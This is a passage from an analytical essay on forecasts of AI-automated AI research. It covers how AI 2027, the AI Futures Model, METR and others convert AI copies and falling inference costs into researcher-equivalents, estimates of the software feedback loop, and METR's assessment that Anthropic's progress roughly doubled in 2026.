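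### How the headcount enters the takeoff forecast

In *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement that sets the scenario's pace after March 2027, the number of copies only loosely determines how fast progress goes. Under its definition of a superhuman coder, the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. That is 900 times the labor of the research staff, before any allowance for skill. OpenBrain's 50,000 coder equivalents would meet the standard for a company with up to about 1,700 researchers.

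Kokotajlo and Lifland then judge that such an AI would speed up algorithmic progress by only a factor of five, because experiments take time to run and people still choose which ones to do. For an AI that can do all of a top researcher's work and runs in the same numbers, they estimate 25, relying heavily on surveys of AI researchers. For the two stages of superintelligence after that, they use 250 and 2,000.

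To get dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers alone would take to get from one stage to the next with a fixed stock of chips, then shorten that time by the speedup. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the rest of a superhuman AI researcher's job. If it can't, their median for the step between the two is four years of human work, which takes about 0.3 years as the speedup rises from 5 to 25 during the step. Their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Increasing OpenBrain's workforce from 200,000 copies to 400,000 would not change this calculation unless they also changed their judgment of the speedup.

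### How AI 2027 has fared

Dean's hardware forecast has held up well so far. The forecast was for the leading company to average 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and to average 4 million and spend about $40 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had 1.1 million, and its estimate for the end of that year was 1.74 million. If OpenAI triples its capacity during 2026, it will average a little over 3 million. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year.

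Dean's forecast of how the company would use its chips, which Dean had called a best guess, was less accurate. Dean estimated that OpenAI used 4% of its compute for research experiments and 40% for training runs in 2024, whereas Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other research used more compute than final training runs. Dean also expected serving customers to take 30% of compute in 2025, while Epoch AI puts it at half. If companies keep using that much compute to serve customers, they will have less left for AI researchers and their experiments than OpenBrain had.

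The scenario's March 2027 date is three months away, but in mid-2026 OpenAI's agents still often needed help from people with tasks of a few hours. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added a note that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

### Models that don't count copies

In December 2025 some of the same forecasters replaced their timeline and takeoff models with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*. With Lifland's settings, its median date for a superhuman coder is December 2031, five years later than in a comparable version of the old model. About two of those years come from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had a bug and neglected diminishing returns to research. Slower growth in chips and staff adds another year, and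 so does counting experiment compute, which the old model left out. Revised settings account for the rest.

The new model treats coding and research taste separately. It divides coding into many tasks. Once the company's AI is capable enough to do a task, compute assigned to that task counts as labor alongside any people working on it, at an exchange rate that improves as the AI does. Extra labor on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The model then raises total coding labor to a power of about 0.5, its parallel-work exponent, so a hundred times as many coders count as about ten times the labor. This labor and the available experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each.

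AI Futures Project also uses the automated coder, a newer and more modest milestone than the superhuman coder. An automated coder can do the work of a company's whole coding staff. A forecaster who uses this milestone doesn't have to assume a workforce of any particular size beyond the staff it replaces.

Some of Davidson's later work, with Tom Houlden, expresses AI progress as an increase in the number of parallel workers. AI Futures Project considers research taste a much more natural unit. Once coding is automated, additional coders add less and less because they run short of compute for experiments, while an AI with better taste gets more out of the experiments the company can already run. This is a good reason to distrust raw headcounts, but taste is harder to measure than tokens. The forecasters estimate how quickly taste will improve from how fast AI has passed through the human range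 in other skills, which may not be a reliable guide.

According to gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, a 2026 update moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. This partly reversed an earlier move to later dates.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) represents AI labor only by f, the fraction of AI research and development that AI has automated, rather than by a number of AI workers. If the human staff supplies labor L, the total is L ÷ (1 − f), because people can spend all their time on the work that remains. Automating 80% of the work multiplies labor by five, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. In this model, running more copies of an AI adds labor only if they can take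 over more of the work. In most of the 40 simulated futures that METR plots, automation reaches 99% by the early to mid-2030s.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mainly compares the growth rates of total AI research effort and human research effort. If AI effort keeps its much higher growth rate after it matches the human total, overall research effort will start to grow at roughly the AI rate. An exchange rate between AI and human labor would affect when the two totals meet, but matter much less to what happens afterwards.

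### The headcounts side by side

The table's last column multiplies copies by speed where the forecasters give no total. Greenblatt's figure includes a factor of four for the longer hours an AI can work. The other figures count people thinking around the clock and would be at least three times as large if converted to eight-hour workdays, so the gap between Greenblatt and the rest is wider than the table shows.

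| Source | Date | Budget | Copies | Speed of each copy | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes | 2022 | 10^30 FLOP, spent over a year | 300 million | Human speed | 300 million |
| Finnveden | 2023 | 10^21 FLOP per second | 500,000 | 50 tokens per second | 23 million if a token equals a second of thought |
| Davidson | 2023 | One company's training chips | Not given | Not given (40 million tokens per second in total) | 40 million, or 40,000 after a thousandfold discount |
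| Greenblatt | About the end of 2024 | $15 million an hour | Not given | Not given | 20,000 |
| AI 2027, for March 2027 | April 2025 | About 400,000 H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 30 times human speed | 1.5 million coders |
| AI 2027, for June 2027 | April 2025 | About 600,000 H100-equivalents | 250,000 | Between 30 and 50 times human speed | 7.5 to 12.5 million, before any discount for quality |
| AI 2027, for September 2027 | April 2025 | About 800,000 H100-equivalents | 300,000 | 50 times human speed | 15 million |
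| Dean, table for late 2027 | April 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 600,000 | 32 times human speed | 19 million |
| Dean, summary for late 2027 | April 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1 million | 50 times human speed | 50 million |

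## What makes the exchange rate rise or fall?

Greenblatt's 20,000 AI experts could become a million in a year only if each one needed much less compute to run. The exchange rate between chips and researchers rises as developers find ways to get the same performance with less compute. It can also fall, because models often reach a new ability by thinking for much longer, which takes more compute.

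### How fast prices fall

In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance was falling. For each of six benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), it chose scores that earlier models had reached and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match each score. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. The median was 200-fold when only data from January 2024 onward was included.

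These rates are probably too high for research labor. Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, because their price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an answer. Developers may also have trained models on benchmark questions, which raises scores without making the models more useful. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges both problems and estimates the decline at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

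Newer estimates track the cost of a whole answer. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. Some costs have fallen much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that in January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a drop that *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts at about 725-fold. That is more than 80-fold a year, so this case is a poor guide to the average.

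Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run entire benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, costs fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Even for GPQA Diamond, where they had the most data, the central estimate of 5.3-fold has a wide 90% interval, from 2.4 to 11.5. For software engineering, they had too few models to be confident that costs fell at all.

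*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate of how fast prices fall. Its price index covers 3,208 models, including many that aren't the cheapest for their quality. Adjusted for quality, prices halved each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. A company running its own AI researchers can pick the most efficient model it has, so the estimates based on the cheapest models are more relevant. Zhu also found that dropping benchmarks with signs of contamination changed the yearly rate by a factor of about 1.6, which is a reason to be wary of all these figures.

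### How much of the fall is software

Better software raises the number of researchers per H100-equivalent, but prices can fall without any change in that number. If an AI company accepts a smaller profit margin, its customers pay less, but its chips produce the same labor as before. Cheaper chips let the company buy more H100-equivalents for the same money, but they don't by themselves increase the labor each one supplies.

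Gundlach and colleagues isolated the effect of better software by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition keeps profit margins on these models thin, so their prices should roughly track costs. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of matching a given score with the best-value open models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware gets about 30% cheaper a year for the same performance, and removing that effect leaves a 3.2-fold annual drop. The same calculation for a math benchmark gives 3.3-fold. Better software therefore roughly triples the exchange rate each year for work that models can already do.

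Newer chips can also raise the rate, because capacity for running agents has recently grown faster than arithmetic capacity. The threefold estimate may already include some gains of this kind, because Gundlach and colleagues removed only the average improvement in hardware.

Much of the software gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning. Developers also make each token cheaper, for instance by compressing the stored results a chip has to fetch, and train models to reason in fewer words. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, almost a ninefold drop. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A forecast based only on tokens per researcher-day would have overestimated the gain.

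Epoch AI expects limits to this progress. Below some size, a model may be too small to work well as a general agent, no matter how good its teacher model is. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, which matters more for open-ended research than for multiple-choice science questions.

### New abilities are expensive at first

Prices can fall only for tasks that some model can do. METR (2026) defines one measure of efficiency as the least an agent can spend to reach a fixed score, which is finite only if the agent can reach that score. The exchange rate is zero for a research task that no current model can do. It becomes positive when a model first succeeds, though the cost may be high.

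Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the model with the best score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. In their illustration, inference gets 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much of it, so the best available result costs 10 times as much. Roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, though the share was much smaller for math and software engineering.

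A given model's benchmark scores rise more and more slowly as it uses more tokens, then level off, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Newer models tend to score higher with the same number of tokens.

A bigger inference bill can still leave the exchange rate unchanged if the task is also bigger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a Redwood Research post by Greenblatt, separates the two cases by comparing the AI's cost with what a person would cost for the same task. Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and a one-hour task costs $1.20 in inference, or 1% as much. If an eight-hour task costs $9.60, the bill is eight times larger but still 1% of what the person would cost, so the same money buys as much labor as before.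 If the eight-hour task instead costs $480, the model costs half as much as the person, and the same budget buys only a fiftieth as much labor on tasks of that length.

Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second case, and argues that it can't drive progress for long because the cost soon approaches that of human labor. Ord's finding that agents cost more per hour of work near the limit of their abilities is evidence of this kind of scaling. But Ord compared models that were all state of the art at release, and as Epoch AI points out in reply, this leaves out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly decline brings the cost to $5,000 after a year and $500 after two.

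Costs may well fall fastest just after a new ability appears. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, costs fell 31-fold a year in the top group and 1.7-fold in the bottom one. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that AI experts will be scarce only briefly. But benchmark performance is easier to distill into a small model than expert research is, so the cost of AI researchers could fall more slowly.

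### More copies, faster copies or smarter ones

A company that prefers a few fast copies to many slow ones can already speed them up considerably. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has an "Ultrafast" mode that generates about 750 tokens a second on special Cerebras chips, around 14 times its normal pace, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. That is faster than the speed Dean projected for AI researchers in late 2027.

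The company can also run smarter copies, by using a larger model or letting the model think for longer. To compare this with running more copies, Davidson converts quality into quantity. Davidson starts with human researchers, asking how much faster research would go if they were all somewhat better, and how many extra researchers of the original quality would give the same speedup.

In Davidson's illustration, making researchers one standard deviation more productive speeds up research by 1.5 times, as much as tripling their number would. The method assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies research speed by the same factor. An improvement of two standard deviations would therefore make research 2.25 times as fast, equivalent to having nine times as many researchers. A tenfold speedup would require an improvement of nearly six standard deviations, equivalent to having about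 500 times as many researchers.

Davidson uses extra copies to stand in for higher AI quality, but doesn't think 500 ordinary researchers could replace one genius. Critics argue that an AI smarter than anyone before it might quickly find ideas that no number of lesser researchers would have reached. This substitution is an error, but the model also wrongly assumes that adding copies keeps helping forever. Davidson hopes the two errors roughly cancel, which they will if each improvement in quality keeps speeding up research by the same factor.

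The number of copies a better model can replace is very sensitive to how much it speeds up research. Davidson's median settings imply that a model with ten times the effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would make research four times as fast, but a second calculation, based partly on a survey of AI researchers, gave 2.2 times. If tripling the number of copies makes research 1.5 times as fast, switching to the better model is equivalent to running about 43 times as many copies of the original under the first estimate, and about 8 times as many under the second.

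### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that quality and quantity are interchangeable only within a task. If they were interchangeable across all of research, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and models research as many separate tasks instead.

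In this model, capability (α) is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency (ν) is the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks, so it plays the role of the exchange rate. A company with compute Z has X = νZ researcher-equivalents. It also has L human researchers, who do the tasks that AI can't. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, which means not very easily. As long as AI labor is plentiful for its share of the tasks, total research capacity is:

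> R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With unlimited AI labor, R approaches L ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)). An AI that can do half the tasks can raise capacity to at most 5.9 times that of the human staff. If it can do 90% of them, the ceiling is about 370 times. At σ = 0, where extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, the ceiling becomes L ÷ (1−α), the formula in METR's simple timelines model.

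Both quantities improve as AI technology advances. When the level of technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η%, the efficiency elasticity, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ%, the capability elasticity. Two other parameters determine how hard the next advance is. One is λ, the parallel-work exponent, and the other is β, which is higher if ideas get harder to find more quickly. Tadepalli combines these into two measures of returns:

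> efficiency returns = λη ÷ β
>
> capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1−σ) × β)

Tadepalli's main result is that AI research can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people only if both returns exceed 1. If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. If only capability improves fast enough, the company spreads its AI labor over more tasks without getting enough extra labor to do them.

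Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by combining Gundlach and colleagues' threefold software gain with three estimates from training, which gives efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth, in logarithms, is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli estimates the capability returns at 3.45 from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. This is the weaker estimate because the spread of task lengths comes from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, which may not closely resemble a researcher's job.

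Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency's growth rate mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out experiment compute. It also counts better-than-human research taste only as efficiency on a single task, so it could understate what very capable AIs would add.

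### From 20,000 to a million

Suppose a company starts with 20,000 researcher-equivalents, and the number grows either 20-fold or 50-fold a year.

| Yearly growth | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 42,000 | 89,000 | 400,000 | 8 million |
| 50-fold | 53,000 | 141,000 | 1 million | 50 million |

The workforce doubles every 2.8 months in the slower case and every 2.1 months in the faster one. The difference hardly matters for the first half-year, but after two years the workforce is more than six times as large in the faster case.

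If the company triples its compute spending each year, as Greenblatt assumed, the cost of the labor must fall about 7-fold a year for 20-fold growth and about 17-fold a year for 50-fold growth. The best-value open models got 4.6 times cheaper a year on GPQA Diamond, which would give only 14-fold growth. The 20-fold case therefore needs somewhat faster progress, and the 50-fold case needs something closer to the 31-fold decline in the highest-scoring group. A decline that fast is possible for an ability that has only just appeared, but it is less likely to last a second year.

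How useful the extra workers are depends on how much of the job they can do. The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers and gives total research capacity in researcher-equivalents.

| AI researcher-equivalents | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4,800 | 20,000 |
| 400,000 | 5,700 | 147,000 |
| 1 million | 5,800 | 207,000 |

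Greenblatt assumes AIs that match top human experts, so nearly the whole headcount would add to research capacity. But if the AIs can do only half the tasks, 980,000 extra researcher-equivalents add about as much capacity as hiring 200 more people. In that case, the company would do far better to spend the compute on training an AI that can do more of the job.

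## How much faster would research go with that many AI researchers?

A company that gained a thousand times as much research labor would almost certainly not do research a thousand times as fast, because the new workers would often duplicate one another's efforts and would all need chips to test their ideas. The size of the speedup depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well. With some published values, a thousandfold increase in labor barely changes the pace of research, and with others it makes research hundreds of times as fast. METR's investigation of Anthropic in late 2026 suggests that the company is so far improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

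### Labor, experiments and progress

Economists describe research with a production function, an equation for how much output a set of inputs yields. Here the output is better AI software, which includes data and training methods as well as code. Call the quality of the software A, research labor L and experiment compute K. A common version has two steps:

> research effort: E = [½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))
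>
> growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The equal weights of ½ are only for illustration. As before, λ is the parallel-work exponent and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find.

To isolate the effect of λ, suppose experiments need no compute, so effort is just labor. A thousand times the labor then makes progress a thousand times as fast if λ = 1, but only about 32 times as fast if λ = 0.5, which is roughly what the AI Futures Model assumes for coding. An exponent below 1 accounts for researchers unknowingly trying the same idea or having to wait for a colleague to finish before they can start.

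The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how easily labor can replace experiment compute. For example, a company with plenty of researchers and few chips might design each experiment more carefully or run only the most promising ones. The table shows what happens if labor grows while experiment compute stays fixed. All figures are multiples of the starting level.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor, if λ = 0.5 |
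|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 18 |

At σ = 0, extra researchers have nothing to do, because every experiment needs labor and compute in a fixed ratio. At 0.5, effort can't double, however many researchers the company adds. At 1 or above, effort has no ceiling.

### Two estimates from the same data

The top and bottom rows of the table roughly match two estimates of σ from a 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who tried to infer it from the choices AI companies make. Chan and colleagues rely on this study when they discuss whether a compute shortage could prevent rapid acceleration.

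Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They reason that when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy much more compute per employee if it can easily substitute compute for labor, and hardly any more if it can't. Compute became far cheaper over the period while wages stayed fairly flat, and the companies bought enough extra compute to imply a σ of 2.58. This means that each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with about 2.6% more research compute per employee.

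Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, dividing research compute by the compute in a frontier training run, because a realistic test of a new idea may have to grow with the largest models. Experiments measured this way became more expensive, since training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, yet companies didn't replace them with labor. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but well within the margin of error of zero.

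Whitfill and Wu lean toward the result near zero. They argue that if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate. But their data are thin, because they knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. That comes close to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the estimate. They also treated all labor as alike, so we can learn little from their results about researchers who are faster or better than the ones companies could hire.

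The shortage of compute is therefore much less serious if small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and that more research might improve them.

### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

Sceptics of rapid acceleration also point out that AI researchers run on chips that could be running experiments. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to cut its experiment compute to add millions of AI researchers, whereas the table assumes that experiment compute stays the same.

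In Greenblatt's simpler production function, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tadepalli (2026) uses it to analyze Anthropic in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The function also gives a rough idea of how to divide the chips. If AI does all the research, progress is fastest with 55% of the research chips running AI researchers and 45% running experiments. Progress is half as fast with 95% on researchers, and a little over a third as fast with 5%. Nominal headcounts based on every inference chip are therefore too high even for a company with no customers, unless it has other chips for experiments.

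In this equation, the best split of chips between AI researchers and experiments stays the same as each researcher needs less compute. If σ is below 1, the company should instead move chips from researchers to experiments as that happens.

Compute per researcher has varied a lot at AI companies, which gives some reason to doubt that compute limits research so tightly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and an annualized rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a 90-fold increase. If its research staff grew 2.4-fold a year, the average for leading companies, spending per researcher rose about sixfold. Researchers still made progress with about a sixth of today's budget each, so adding labor without adding chips would not necessarily stop research.

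This evidence is limited, though. A thousandfold increase in labor would cut compute per researcher by much more than a factor of six. Training runs were also smaller in 2023, so a researcher then may have been able to run about as many frontier-scale experiments as one can now. The spending figures also include chips used to serve customers.

### Choosing better experiments

AI researchers could also get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure this part of research taste by how much compute a model needs to match a human expert's result. A model that needs half as much has a multiplier of 2, because the savings are equivalent to doubling its compute.

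TasteVal has eight research problems, including choosing training data and fine-tuning existing models. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding model, the same in every run, writes the code, so the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect its score. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and used the best attempt as the standard.

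Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did. In Greenblatt's equation, 2.3 times the experiment compute makes progress about 45% faster with no extra labor. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

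The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have quickly become better at reaching an expert's level with little compute, but their progress beyond that level has been slower. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, so their results probably overstate the models' taste in research where it takes months to learn whether an idea worked.

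They tried putting their estimates into the AI Futures Model, assuming that TasteVal measures taste in frontier research and that the recent trend continues. The probability that improvements in taste alone can sustain ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These large changes rest on only eight problems and about a year of fast improvement, but they show that better judgment could matter a lot even if extra copies of the AI add little.

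### Steps that have to wait

Some research can't go faster, no matter how many researchers work on it. In a simple production function with λ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in labor makes progress a thousand times as fast, and infinite labor makes it infinitely fast. Chan and colleagues, citing Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026), point out that this can't be right, because researchers must solve some problems in order and hardware has a maximum speed. Economists have tested such functions mainly on fields that grew by a few percent a year.

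The most obvious of these steps is training, which can take three months or more for a frontier model. If a new model takes a year to develop, including three months of training, unlimited labor could make development at most four times as fast, because the training would still take three months. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving a model after its main training run or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. It isn't clear how far either approach can go.

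### The software feedback loop

A one-time increase in labor would speed up research once, but AI research also improves the AI researchers. If better software halves the compute each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many, and they may find the next improvement sooner. If research accelerates this way without more chips, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion.

Chan and colleagues model this loop for a company that has automated all its research. They leave out limits from compute and data, and assume that research effort rises in proportion to software quality, so E = k × A for some constant k. The production function then becomes:

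> growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ ÷ β. If r is above 1, each improvement in software raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down.

Chan and colleagues average estimates of λ and β from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about today's pace for training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. After 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

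This calculation doesn't use the millions of nominal researcher-equivalents. Chan and colleagues start from the current rate of progress, so they leave out any jump in pace when AI labor first takes over from a few thousand people. Such a jump would shorten all the doublings.

The estimates of r are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values below 1, at which the loop dies out.

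### Why is the exponent so high?

At λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made the others more productive. This value is hard to reconcile with the 0.5 in the AI Futures Model or Greenblatt's 0.55, both of which allow for researchers slowing one another down or running short of compute.

Most of the gap may come from how the forecasters treat compute. The AI Futures Model and Greenblatt count experiment compute as a separate input. Ho and Whitfill's estimates come from years in which staff and compute grew together, and as Chan and colleagues note, such estimates can attribute gains from extra compute to researchers. Suppose Greenblatt's equation is right, research staff grow 2.4-fold a year and compute grows fourfold. Progress then becomes three times as fast each year. An estimate based only on staff would give labor an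 exponent of about 1.26, although the exponent in his equation is 0.55.

Ho and Whitfill also measure labor by counting the authors who publish in an area. If useful ideas came from neighboring fields that were growing faster, their count would understate the growth in labor and make each researcher look more productive. If the neighboring fields were growing more slowly, the error would go the other way.

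The exponent λ affects how quickly the loop accelerates even when r stays the same. With λ = 0.5 and β lowered to 0.36, r is still about 1.39 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months. But each doubling raises the growth rate by only about 10%, so a tenfold increase in pace takes about 44 months instead of 17.

Algorithms that help large models much more than small ones are another possible source of bias. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Some measured software progress would then depend on growth in training compute, and would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. Davidson thinks this would slow the loop only slightly if, as seems likely, companies measure their progress every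 few months.

The underlying measurements are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions changes some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of that progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. But most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

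In July 2026 METR announced *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and colleagues on when this loop could sustain itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues interpreted the paper to mean that gains from automation hadn't reached that point, but that newer systems were probably getting close. To be more precise, forecasters would need to know how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

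### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to some of this information. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff reviewed internal records and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, work that took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models itself.

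Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

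That interval doesn't account for several choices METR had to make in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger.

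Much of the evidence for a doubling is not public. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgment partly on trust. The redactions include details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down, which may be the most useful part for this question.

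METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024: a one-time gain from training models to reason at length. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's public index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained this way, and coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's scores showed no such break until late 2025, so METR may have measured the same gain arriving later at Anthropic. This explanation fits the public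 scores well, but METR's 80% rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't see, so they can't tell whether that evidence rules it out.

### How much labor does a doubled pace imply?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have more than doubled research labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers the increase in labor from the increase in pace. Overall progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and training compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to be three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because both the speedup and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

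Cotra then assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that compute hasn't had an extra boost. Under these assumptions, software progress rises with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold increase takes four to nine times the labor. Because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, Cotra thinks it may take about ten times the labor today.

These multiples refer to existing employees working faster rather than to additional employees. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt discusses an earlier claim by Anthropic. The piece defines a fourfold speedup as one where the company would be as happy with its AI as with no AI and employees who did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. When the piece was published earlier in 2026, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic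 had reached that level.

Other evidence on the size of the speedup is mixed:

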